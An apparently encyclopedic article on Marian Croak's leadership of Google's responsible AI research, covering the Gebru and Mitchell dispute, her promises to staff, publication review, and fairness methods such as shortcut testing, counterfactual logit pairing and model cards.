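# Marian Croak on responsible AI at Google

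## Croak's career and the dispute at Google before February 2021

Marian Croak, an American engineer best known for helping to move telephone calls onto the internet, took charge of Google's research on responsible AI in February 2021. Responsible AI means work to make AI systems fair, safe, private, explainable and accountable. Croak describes it as the technical realisation of the AI Principles, the rules that Google published for its own AI work in 2018. Her views are of interest mostly because her organisation's task included finding faults in the AI of the company that funded it, and because she took over during a public dispute about how far such research could go. There is little evidence of what she thinks, and much of it comes from interviews that Google staff conducted for Google's own blog.

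### From social psychology to telephone networks

Before going into engineering, Croak finished a doctorate in social psychology and quantitative analysis at the University of Southern California in 1982. She told Hejazi Moghadam (2021), in *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google*, that her dissertation dealt with the social factors behind bias between groups and behind altruism. In *Positively connected*, an interview with the US patent office (USPTO), she traced her interest in altruism to her childhood in New York City, where she noticed how often people walked past someone who needed help and wanted to know what would make them stop.

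Croak took her first job in 1982 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. She worked in human factors, the study of how people use technology, and then moved into network engineering. AT&T ran separate networks for voice and data, and Croak thought one network could carry both. An ordinary telephone call holds a circuit open between two people for as long as they talk. Internet telephony turns the voice into digital data, splits it into small packets, sends them over the same network as email and web pages, and reassembles them in order quickly enough to sound like speech.

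Colleagues resisted, and some dismissed the internet as a toy and doubted that it could ever match the voice network for quality or scale, according to *Sending Your Voice Over the Internet?*, a profile from Croak's old university, USC Viterbi. Croak has since given the doubters some credit. She told Friedman and Burr (2021), in *Googler Marian Croak is now in the Inventors Hall of Fame*, that the technology did not work reliably at first and that the criticism pointed her to problems she had not thought of. This is an engineer's way of valuing critics, as people who find defects to fix. It fits less well when critics ask whether a system is needed at all, as the researchers Croak later inherited had also asked about certain systems.

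The donation technology also came out of a network problem. Viewers voting by phone on *American Idol* kept overloading AT&T's lines, so Croak's team moved the votes to text messages. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they adapted the system to let people donate by text. USC Viterbi reports that they made the patent, one of more than 200 in Croak's name, freely available to charities.

Croak joined Google in 2014. She first worked on expanding internet access in poorer countries, laying fibre in Africa and putting public Wi-Fi into Indian railway stations. She later moved to site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services such as YouTube running. She also led a Black leadership group, and told the USPTO that in this role she represented more than 4,000 Black employees. None of these posts was in AI research. She came to AI with experience of running large systems and a long-standing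 belief that engineers should judge a technology by its effect on people.

### What the AI Principles promised

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018 under pressure from its own staff. The company had built AI to analyse drone footage for the US military under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

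They set seven objectives. AI applications should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, respect privacy, meet high standards of scientific excellence, and go only to uses that accord with the other six. Google then listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
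- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- tools that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of international norms
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with generally recognised principles of human rights and international law

The first item is weaker than it looks because it lets Google proceed despite a material risk of harm if Google itself believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Google also said it would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

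Two of the objectives are directly relevant to the later dispute. In the one on bias, Google acknowledges that telling fair from unfair bias is not always simple and that the answer differs between cultures, which leaves open who decides. In the one on scientific excellence, Google states a commitment to "open inquiry, intellectual rigor, integrity, and collaboration". The principles do not specify what happens when open inquiry by Google's researchers leads to an unwelcome conclusion about Google's products.

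### The paper on large language models

That case arose in 2020 in the Ethical AI team, a small group within Google Research led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru already had a reputation for showing that other companies' products were unfair. Her 2018 study of facial recognition found that the software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time and made almost no errors on white men, according to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

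The new paper was about large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict missing or following words. Gebru and Mitchell wrote it with the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and several others. The subject concerned Google more directly. Its language model BERT, which had 340 million adjustable parameters in 2019, had become part of its search engine, and by early 2021 Google had a model, Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion. In the published version, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big is too big for a language model.

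"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the environmental effects of training language models. It cited an earlier estimate that training one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That figure included an automated search for the best design; training a basic BERT model took roughly the energy of a flight across America. The paper was at least as concerned with who would be harmed. It questioned why people in the Maldives or Sudan should suffer the climate effects of ever larger English models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

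Their most detailed argument in the paper is that a huge sample of the web is not a representative sample of people. OpenAI collected the training text for its model GPT-2 by following links from the forum Reddit, where 67% of US users in 2016 were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make the sample less representative. One large dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, which removed text written by and for gay and transgender people along with the pornography. Checking a finished model for bias does not fully fix this, because the automatic tools for detecting abusive language have their own biases and an auditor has to know in advance which groups to look for. They proposed budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as the budget covers.

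"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that the field was wasting effort. Models were scoring well on benchmarks (fixed tests for comparing AI models) meant to measure language understanding, but the paper argued that they were trained only on the form of language and had no access to its meaning. It called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together according to probability, without reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning themselves, which makes fluent output easy to trust and easy to misuse. For example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The claim that the models understand nothing is the most contestable in the paper and rests partly on a theoretical argument, but the points about cost and data don't depend on it.

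"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also considers the benefits that could be lost by slowing work on larger language models. Better models improve speech recognition, and therefore captions for deaf people. The paper suggests that there may be other ways to achieve these benefits, and that if large models prove necessary, developers could look for safeguards such as watermarks in synthetic text. Its recommendations are fairly mild given the dispute it caused: weighing the costs first, documenting the data, talking to the people a system may hurt, and putting some research into directions other than size.

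### Gebru's exit

In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, ordered Gebru to retract the paper. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, writes that Kacholia gave the order in a last-minute video meeting. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, report that the demand was to either withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it.

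Gebru described the meeting in an email to an internal list for women at Google and their allies, which Platformer published in full. She wrote that the invitation appeared on her calendar about two and a half hours beforehand. She had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. She had until 27 November to retract it. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she could not learn who had written them. She complained more broadly that Google held no leader accountable for the treatment of women and minorities. She advised colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity and to seek outside pressure, for instance from Congress.

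Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. The reviewers then found that it did not meet Google's standard for publication because it left out recent work on making large models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru responded with conditions, including that Google name everyone consulted in the review, and wrote that if Google did not meet them, she would leave and work on an end date. Google accepted this as a resignation.

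Gebru's early notice to the policy staff does not contradict Dean's point about the deadline, because telling people about a paper is different from submitting it for review. Dean's complaint about missing research is weaker. The draft had 128 references, and according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), it mentioned work on cheaper models and on measuring bias, and argued that this work had not gone far enough. Dean may still be partly right, because measuring bias is not the same as reducing it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. If that was the normal practice, Google was holding this paper to an unusual standard, whatever the draft's faults.

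On 2 December Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out. She said she had asked to discuss a last date after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she got back. Both sides agree that she set conditions and raised the possibility of leaving, but they disagree about whether that amounts to resigning when Google chose the date. Gebru calls it a dismissal, while Google maintains that she resigned.

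The paper appeared in March 2021 under four names, one of them the transparent pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to the acknowledgments, the paper had seven authors, and an employer had required some of them to remove their names.

### The researchers' demands and Mitchell's lockout

On 16 December the Ethical AI team sent its demands to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. According to *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020), the researchers wanted Kacholia's removal from their reporting chain, apologies to Gebru from Kacholia and Dean, and an offer for Gebru to return at a higher level. They also asked for a public commitment to academic integrity and insisted on the freedom to do research that contested Google's short-term interests and revenue. NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted*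 (2020) adds that they pleaded with the company not to punish Gebru's supporters. Pichai had by then promised an investigation and acknowledged that the episode had led some employees to question their place at Google.

Mitchell continued to lead the team and criticised the company in public. On 19 January 2021 Google locked her out of its network. The company told Kahn (2021), in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, that its systems had detected an account copying thousands of files and sharing them with several outside accounts. Mitchell said she had used software to scan emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru, Kahn (2021) reported a month later in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. The two accounts do not contradict each other, since Google described the sharing of files and Mitchell described what she was looking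 for. The new union at Google's parent company, of which she was a member, said it was concerned that the lockout was retaliation.

### The reorganisation of February 2021

A few days after Gebru's exit, Croak moderated a meeting with Dean and Kacholia on one side and researchers and the Black Googlers Network, an employee group, on the other. On 18 February, Google announced that she would lead a new centre for responsible AI within Google Research.

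She took over the Ethical AI team and other groups working on fairness, including people in computer vision and language processing and the engineers who build fairness tools, according to Grant and Bass, citing a person familiar with the change. Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research* (2021), citing Reuters, put the total at ten teams. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) refers to dozens, which may reflect later additions or a looser definition of a team.

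Kacholia lost oversight of these researchers, which was one of the things the Ethical AI team had asked for. But the team also lost Samy Bengio, a manager it had not complained about and whom Gebru and Mitchell regarded as an ally. He had supervised the group until then, and he resigned in April (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*). The new centre was not independent in its reporting line, because Croak would report to Dean, who by his own account had made the decision on the paper together with Kacholia.

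Google fired Mitchell the next day, 19 February. In a statement to Axios, quoted in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), it cited violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data. The same day, it told staff it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit. It would not disclose the findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), but it announced changes to how it handled research, diversity and departures.

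Croak was already in charge of the team when Google dismissed Mitchell, its second leader. Grant and Bass, writing on the day of Croak's appointment, describe Mitchell as still locked out, and AFP puts the dismissal a day later. At least one later account, Kanebridge News' *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff* (a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article from May 2021), wrongly places the dismissal before Croak's appointment. None of these reports says whether Croak had a part in the decision or knew that it was coming.

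## Croak's promises and the staff's response, 2021 to 2022

In an interview that Google published with the news of her appointment on 18 February 2021, Croak told Hejazi Moghadam that responsible AI was a new field and that most institutions had written their principles only in the previous five years. She said people fought over what the principles meant because they were very abstract. "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" she asked. She found the conflict polarising and wanted people to talk "in a more diplomatic way, perhaps, than we're having it now".

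She was right that the definitions are unsettled. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. One person might call the model fair if it approves the same share of applicants from two groups, and another if it makes mistakes equally often in both. When the groups repay at different rates, a useful model usually cannot meet both definitions. Google conceded in its progress report for 2021 that nobody had fully answered how to define fairness for AI.

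In the dispute that brought Croak to the job, the Ethical AI team complained about how managers had treated Gebru and her paper, and about the lack of consequences for those managers. VentureBeat pointed out that the interview and its video didn't mention Gebru, Mitchell or any steps to rebuild trust, which the team had asked for. Croak talked about self-driving cars and diagnosing disease but not about large language models, the subject of the paper. Gebru told VentureBeat that she had admired Croak and confided in her, and that it was "incredibly hurtful to see her legitimizing" what Dean and his subordinates had done. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, wrote on Twitter that there was "zero accountability" for the previous three months, according to Axios.

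Two months earlier, Gebru had told MIT Technology Review (2020) that leaders who police someone's tone come to see that person as a troublemaker and anyone who defends her as a problem too. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, Mitchell said that human resources had called her unlikable, aggressive and self-promotional, based on colleagues' complaints. Google said it had found no evidence that anyone in the department used those words. Both women had also reported allegations of harassment and bullying to Dean. Some of Bloomberg's sources said that when one accused man later threatened to sue, company lawyers suggested that the women who had reported him hire their own counsel. Google called many of these accounts inaccurate.

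Given that history, the team had reason to hear Croak's call for diplomacy as a request to complain more quietly. The New Republic argued that the problem was Google's inability to tolerate dissent, not the team's outspokenness. Croak was describing the whole field, though, not Google's staff, and she was more sympathetic in private. Silicon Republic reports that she told employees she respected Gebru and that what had happened to Gebru was unfortunate.

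### The comparison with internet telephony

Croak's model for settling the conflict was her work at AT&T. Putting telephone calls on the internet had meant bringing together internet experts who worked fast and others who were methodical and disciplined. The two groups had "huge conflicts", she told Hejazi Moghadam, but these settled over time, and the system went on to carry billions of calls.

The comparison fits part of her new job. Her organisation, later named Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, combined researchers with engineers who built tools for product teams, and she said Google needed both. Part of the quarrel over Gebru's paper was also technical. Dean told a staff meeting on 19 February that citing environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures was a problem, according to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording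 reveals* (2021). Gebru defended the citation. Engineers can settle such a dispute by measuring, much as they could test whether an internet call was clear enough.

The comparison with AT&T fits the rest of the dispute badly. AT&T's two camps could agree on what a working telephone call was, but responsible AI has no equivalent standard if people disagree about what fairness is, as Croak herself argued. The two sides at Google were also far from equal, since one could withdraw the other's papers and fire them.

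Gebru had offered a compromise. According to Simonite, she wrote a six-page reply to the criticisms of her paper and asked how she might revise it. She then offered to take her name off it if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Google refused. Her email to the women's list at about the same time was much less diplomatic, and Kacholia cited it when she ended Gebru's employment, so tone did play some part. But the terms Google refused were about its review process, and politeness on either side would not have made that process more transparent.

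### Promises to the Ethical AI team

At the meeting on 19 February, the day Google fired Mitchell, Croak accepted responsibility for repairing the damage. She said it would take time and told staff, "Please hold me fully responsible for trying to turn around that situation."

Four months later, Ghaffary (2021), reporting for the technology site Recode, found that several members of the team thought Croak had made empty promises. In the weeks before her appointment she had talked with them informally, and they had drafted a letter asking for structural changes. One researcher, speaking anonymously, said Croak had invited them to help write a charter and told them they should have a say in how they were managed. The researcher said she then "disappeared for a month or two" and came back with a finished reorganisation. The team learned of it from a news article. Croak attributed this to a miscommunication.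 She continued to ask for the team's views and assured them that leaders up to Pichai saw the need for their work.

By June the ten remaining members still had no replacement for Gebru or Mitchell. They took turns running the weekly meeting, chose two members to keep other teams informed, and asked their former bosses for advice. Some newer members did not know whom to ask about Google's research tools or where to look up their own salary. Several sources told Ghaffary that Croak was too senior to be involved day to day.

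Google had met one of the team's demands, but it had not publicly committed to academic freedom, clarified its rules for reviewing research, or offered Gebru and Mitchell their jobs back. Dean had told staff he was sorry that the company had not handled Gebru's exit with more sensitivity, but the team had wanted an apology to both women.

Several members accepted that Croak might mean well but doubted she had the power to change how Google Research worked. That seems the more serious criticism, because she reported to Dean. However, Ghaffary relied on a few people in one small team, most of them anonymous. Bloomberg found other Google researchers in the field who were more hopeful, although they declined to be quoted.

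### The pledge to double the staff

On 11 May 2021 Croak announced at a *Wall Street Journal* event that her team would grow to 200 researchers. Pichai had also committed to a larger operating budget for the team that evaluates code and products for harm and discrimination, according to the newspaper's report, reprinted by Kanebridge News. Croak called the departures of Gebru and Mitchell a tragedy. She said she had taken the post because she thought she could provide some stability and carry on the work.

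A day before the announcement, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, three groups that promote diversity in the field, had said they would stop accepting sponsorship from Google. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise a 2018 staff walkout at Google, said in Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* that the company was promising to double a group it had just "very publicly decimated". She expected it to hire people who would not ask questions that threatened profits. Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the Ethical AI team, called extra staff "nothing but posturing" as long as executives blocked or fired people they found threatening. Another member of the team said the announcement was news to her.

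A year later Google would not give a timeline or any figures for staff or funding, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Hanna, who had left by then, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak replied in a statement that Google was still growing its responsible AI teams and increasing its overall investment in them. Her original promise had no deadline, so slow growth would not have broken it. Hanna had worked on one small team and may not have known the organisation's full size, but Google did and could have settled the dispute by releasing its staff figures.

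Google's published figures cover different groups of people. Croak's target of 200 was for her own researchers and implied that she had about 100 in May 2021. Google's progress report for that year describes her organisation as "growing to 200 experts". *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022), a Google blog post from March 2022, gave a figure of more than 200, but this included Responsible Innovation, a separate group under Jen Gennai that set policy and reviewed projects against the AI Principles. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, from later in 2022, also gave a figure of more than 200, but for everyone at Google whose full-time job was to put responsible AI into practice. In spring 2021, before the pledge, a spokesman had told Bloomberg that "hundreds of people" already worked on responsible AI.

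If Jana's total was only a little over 200, Croak's own organisation was still below its target in March 2022. Jana does not give the size of Gennai's group, so Croak's organisation could have grown a lot by then or hardly at all. Transfers could also change the headcount without Google hiring or losing anyone. Tulsee Doshi, head of product in Croak's organisation, told Tech Brew that the accessibility team had moved to another part of the company.

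### Approval for publications

More researchers would make little difference if they could not publish unwelcome results. In 2020 Google introduced a review for "sensitive topics", described in Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they took up subjects such as analyzing faces or sorting people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, it asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

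One of the three papers was "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models". On 8 February 2021, Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, emailed hundreds of colleagues to say that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required the authors to delete references to Google technology and a finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content. Google denied that the lawyers were trying to control the tone and told Reuters that the paper had used some legal terms inaccurately. That could explain why they removed the word "breach", but it doesn't explain well why they changed "concerns".

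Dean admitted at the February meeting that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said that teams were already trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and that Google would introduce it everywhere by the end of June. She said most papers would need no extra vetting. But in a February memo, Dean gave the legal department a permanent role in advising research leaders on sensitive work, according to Bloomberg.

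In its progress report for 2021, Google said it had updated its paper review process "to increase consistency and transparency". About six months later, it declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had made any changes. Hanna said the problem "never really got resolved". Croak had encouraged the researchers to continue their work, but getting approval was still arduous, and how a paper fared depended heavily on its reviewer. Google may well have changed the forms while reviewers continued to disagree with each other. It did not disclose the new rules or how many papers reviewers had stopped or altered, so nobody outside the company can check whether the process became more consistent.

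Gebru told Bloomberg that when her team could not influence Google from within, it sometimes published a paper instead, because outside attention then led to changes inside the company. The complaint is therefore about influence over products as well as academic freedom, since anyone who could delay a paper could weaken one of the team's few means of changing them.

### Selling ethics to product teams

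Croak's organisation was part of Google Research, separate from the businesses that run Search, Ads and YouTube. Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer in the organisation, told Tech Brew that those businesses were "in no way, shape, or form" required to get ethics reviews from it. He and his colleagues had to persuade product teams that ethics would make their product better. If they failed, the team would carry on without them. Baker said that teams had little incentive to change their work for ethical reasons, and felt pressure to keep the organisation's work as research only.

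Other people at Google could stop a product. Gennai's group ran ethics reviews, but these too were largely voluntary. Google says a team "can request" one before launch, and Search, Ads and YouTube were among those that did, according to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). But a committee in Google's cloud business decided against a product for judging creditworthiness because it might discriminate by race or gender, and in 2021 a council of senior executives ruled that the company should not launch any large language model without a full review. Lemoine's complaint is therefore true of Croak's organisation but not of Google as a whole. Google had given the hardest decisions to a council that included product and business executives, who had commercial reasons to approve a launch.

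Croak said at the *Wall Street Journal* event that responsible development was "fundamental to the good of the business" and that unethical conduct "severely damages the brand". If she was right, product managers had a reason to listen to her staff even though the staff could not give them orders. Lemoine's account partly supports her. He said that YouTube and Safe Search, which hear from customers when something goes wrong, actively sought ethics reviews, but he considered them exceptions.

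One likely reason is that the whole company shares the damage to its brand, perhaps years later, while a delay hurts the product team immediately. The argument is also weakest for harm to people who are not Google's customers, or whose complaints never reach the press. It can also be used against the researchers. Ghaffary reports that Dean called the controversy over Gebru's departure a "reputational hit". A paper that criticises Google's products may also hurt the brand, so a manager who cares only about the brand could suppress the paper instead of fixing the product. There is no sign that Croak valued ethics only for its commercial benefit, and in February she had said that any technology should have a positive impact on society. But her staff needed an argument that would persuade people who did not share that belief.

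Doshi thought the merger itself had given the organisation more influence. Five or six teams that had worked separately now had shared leaders and goals and more visibility at the top of the company, and had been able to set "a much more conscious mission" for responsible AI across Google. Doshi's example was model cards and data cards, short documents that state how a model or dataset was made and tested. The merged teams were building ways to produce them more automatically. This answers part of Lemoine's complaint well, because nobody has to persuade engineers to adopt a practice that comes with their tools, but it does not help when the right advice is to delay or abandon a product.

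Staff were divided. Lemoine, who said Google had just put him on paid leave, still thought the company was "heading in the right direction". Hanna said the remit of responsible AI had not grown. Baker said no amount of money for the team would change who held power: "If they wanted to fire everybody tomorrow, they could."

### Hanna and Baker leave

Hanna left Google on 2 February 2022 and Baker at the end of the month. Both joined the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded after her own departure. Their resignation letters appear together in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022).

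The letter by Hanna, a sociologist, is close to a direct reply to the call for diplomacy, although she does not present it as one. Drawing on the scholar Sara Ahmed, she argued that people who complain learn how an institution really works, including which rules its managers enforce strictly for some people and loosely for others. Croak had wanted less conflict so that the field could advance, but Hanna saw the complaints as evidence of what was wrong, much as Croak had once seen the critics of internet telephony.

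Hanna's main example was Dean's defence of the publication process, which he had said drew on a wide range of researchers, social scientists and ethicists. Hanna, one of only a handful of social scientists on the staff, called this "patently false". Gebru's critics had faulted her for missing a two-week rule, but Hanna also cited an article in which the organisers of the Google walkout said that nearly half of papers got approval a day or less before the deadline.

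Hanna then made a much broader charge, that Google maintains white supremacy behind an appearance of neutrality. She wrote that Google Research had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru. It later had so few Black women that an executive could not report how dissatisfied they were in a staff survey without risking identifying them. These facts show a severe shortage of Black women but do not by themselves establish its cause. The narrower claim about uneven enforcement has better support, because several researchers told Bloomberg the same thing.

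Baker joined Google in 2017 on a fixed-term programme for new graduates and at first gave the company the benefit of the doubt. By 2022 Baker had concluded that its leaders had answered petitions and staff questions only while it suited them, and that they no longer saw a reason to let employees affect the company's direction. Both warmly praised their colleagues on the Ethical AI team, but neither mentioned Croak.

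## How Croak's organisation tested and documented AI, 2021 to 2023

In March 2022 Croak told Jana that her staff measured Google's AI systems on fairness, transparency, interpretability (whether people can understand why a model gave an answer), robustness (whether a system keeps working in new conditions) and privacy. "When gaps occur, we fix them," she said. The staff also checked whether product teams were adopting the practices that she and Gennai recommended.

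Fixing problems was the hard part, because Croak's staff had no power to make a product team change anything. Croak gave her fullest account of the rest of the work in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (Croak, 2023), a review published in January 2023. It lists dozens of projects but gives almost no results, so evidence on whether the methods work has to come from the technical papers. Several of the main ideas are older than her organisation, which deserves credit mostly for developing them into tools that other people could use.

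### The division of labour with Responsible Innovation

Croak and Gennai illustrated their cooperation with a dataset from the Google Translate team. Spanish speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so a system that translates one sentence at a time may lack the information to choose between "he" and "she" in English. The Translate team had built a model that also used the surrounding sentences. To test it, they collected passages from Wikipedia biographies of people from 90 countries. They knew each person's gender, so they could count the wrong pronouns.

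Gennai's staff reviewed the dataset against the AI Principles and recommended publishing a data card with it. Croak's organisation had designed the format, and one of its designers, Mahima Pushkarna, made the card with the Translate team. Google reports that the new model made 67% fewer gender errors than models that translated sentence by sentence. The Translate team was responsible for that improvement, while the review and the card added disclosure. The review was also an easy case, since the researchers had applied for it themselves and the reviewers asked for a document without asking for a delay.

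In January 2023 Croak and Gennai (2023), in *Responsible AI*, described Google's governance as having three parts:

- the AI Principles, which serve as an ethical charter
- education and resources, meaning ethics training and technical tools
- structures and processes, meaning risk assessments, ethics reviews and accountability for executives

Reviewers estimated risk by multiplying the size of a possible harm by its likelihood and frequency. They also considered the harm of not launching, which can favour a doubtful product. For example, a diagnostic tool might go ahead despite doubts about its fairness because patients would otherwise have no alternative.

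Croak's organisation contributed a questionnaire to this scheme, which it introduced inside Google in June 2022. Product teams answered technical questions about their models, received a "maturity" level and got advice on how to reach the next one. Croak used the questionnaire to check adoption, but it relied on teams describing their own work, and Google's account of it includes no scores. Croak and Gennai also wrote that "responsibly and ethically developed products become successful products", but gave no figures to support this.

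### Why a model can pass its tests and still fail

Developers normally test a model on examples held back from its training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explained why this test may not be enough. They call a training process underspecified when it could produce many models with about the same average error on the held-back examples. The test cannot tell these models apart, so the developer gets one of them by chance. Which one may depend only on the random numbers that training starts from.

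D'Amour and colleagues trained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, changing only arbitrary choices of this kind. They then ran stress tests, which check a particular behaviour. A tester can compare results for different groups of people, use data from a different instrument, or change one feature of an example and see whether the answer changes. Models that had performed equally well on the ordinary test performed differently on the stress tests.

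Croak's review explains underspecification as reliance on "spurious correlations", which blurs the useful distinction between underspecification and flawed training data. Sometimes the wrong clue predicts the right answer in the training data, as in a case that D'Amour and colleagues cite. Doctors had drawn in ink around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a model learned to rely on the ink. Fixing that problem requires different data. With underspecification, training may already be able to produce a sound model, but the developer needs a stress test to find it.

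Croak gave the medical example of age misleading a diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with chest X-rays. Patients with fluid around the lungs are slightly older on average than those without it, and an X-ray also shows signs of age. A model might therefore mistake signs of age for signs of fluid, and miss the condition in a young patient or wrongly report it in an old one. But age can also be a legitimate clue, because it affects the risk of many diseases. Brown and colleagues called a model's use of age a shortcut only if it affected fairness without considerably improving performance.

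To test for this, they also trained the model to predict the patient's age, and adjusted the training so that its internal features carried more or less information about age. They trained 125 models at 25 settings. If age was acting as a shortcut, the models with more information about it should be less fair, meaning their rates of correct detections and false alarms would vary more with age.

The correlation was weak on the original data, at 0.22. When Brown and colleagues dropped some patients so that those with fluid were about 11 years older on average, it rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages, they found no significant correlation. Checking whether a model can predict age would have missed this, because among models that predicted age about equally well, the performance gap averaged 1.6% per decade of life after training on the balanced data and 47% after training on the skewed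 data.

A model for identifying skin conditions was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Acne patients in its training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, but changing how much the model encoded age made no significant difference to its fairness. The result was close enough to the usual threshold for statistical significance that a weak effect remains possible, though removing the information about age would probably not have solved the problem.

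The experiments also bear on whether making a model fairer makes it less accurate. In *Responsible AI at Google Research*, Ricco and Prabhu (2023), who led a fairness team there, complained that researchers often describe a trade-off when the two goals are compatible. Brown and colleagues found support for this in a test for enlarged hearts, where some models that relied less on race were fairer and just as accurate. For fluid around the lungs, however, reducing the information about age made the models slightly fairer and less accurate, so developers have to measure the effect in each case.

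### Counterfactual logit pairing

In her review, Croak also announced a free software library for counterfactual logit pairing, a way of training a model not to change its answer when only an identity term changes. Her example of the problem was a toxicity classifier, which estimates whether a comment is abusive, giving different results for "I am a man" and "I am a lesbian".

Garg, Perot and colleagues devised the method at Google (*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, 2018). Their original classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Earlier research had traced this kind of error to training data in which words such as "gay" appear relatively often in abusive comments.

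For each training sentence x, the method makes a copy x′ with a different identity term. The model gives each sentence a raw score, called a logit and written g(x), which it then converts into a probability f(x). Training normally minimises an error J, which measures how far the probability is from the correct label y. Garg and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the two logits:

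total loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

The weight λ sets how much the difference matters. In an invented example, a model gives "My neighbour is a man" a logit of −2.0 (a probability of about 0.12) and "My neighbour is a lesbian" a logit of 0.4 (about 0.60). The logits differ by 2.4, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 1.2. Training can remove the penalty by making the two logits equal, whatever their value. Only the ordinary error J pushes the model towards the correct answer, so a model can treat both sentences equally and still be wrong about both.

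Garg and colleagues trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and swapped 35 identity terms. For non-toxic comments containing these terms, the average gap in probability fell from 0.140 to 0.007 with λ = 1, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The improvement mostly did not extend to 12 other terms they had kept back for testing, where the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.084. A developer therefore has to think of the right terms in advance. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" made a similar point about auditors, who have to think of the right groups.

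The method also treats some sentences as equivalent when they are not. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently. With λ = 5, the model missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. The researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, swapping the term changed how offensive the comment was, so the method can let through some abuse aimed at the group it is meant to protect.

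Simple swaps have other limits. Turning "Christians go to church" into its natural counterpart, "Jews go to temple", requires changing both the group and the place of worship. The method also can't be applied to a comment that attacks a group without using any listed term.

### Model cards and data cards

Mitchell, Gebru and seven colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), when Mitchell and Gebru still worked together at Google. In her review, Croak calls this "our earlier work" and names neither Mitchell nor Gebru.

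A card is one or two pages long and has nine sections: details of the model, its intended use, factors that may affect its performance, the measures used, the evaluation data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to give results for combinations of groups as well as for each group. Their example was a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The judges noted that the company hired both women and Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people were men in factories, so Black women had no chance of a job. A model can likewise perform well on average for women and for dark-skinned people but poorly for dark-skinned women.

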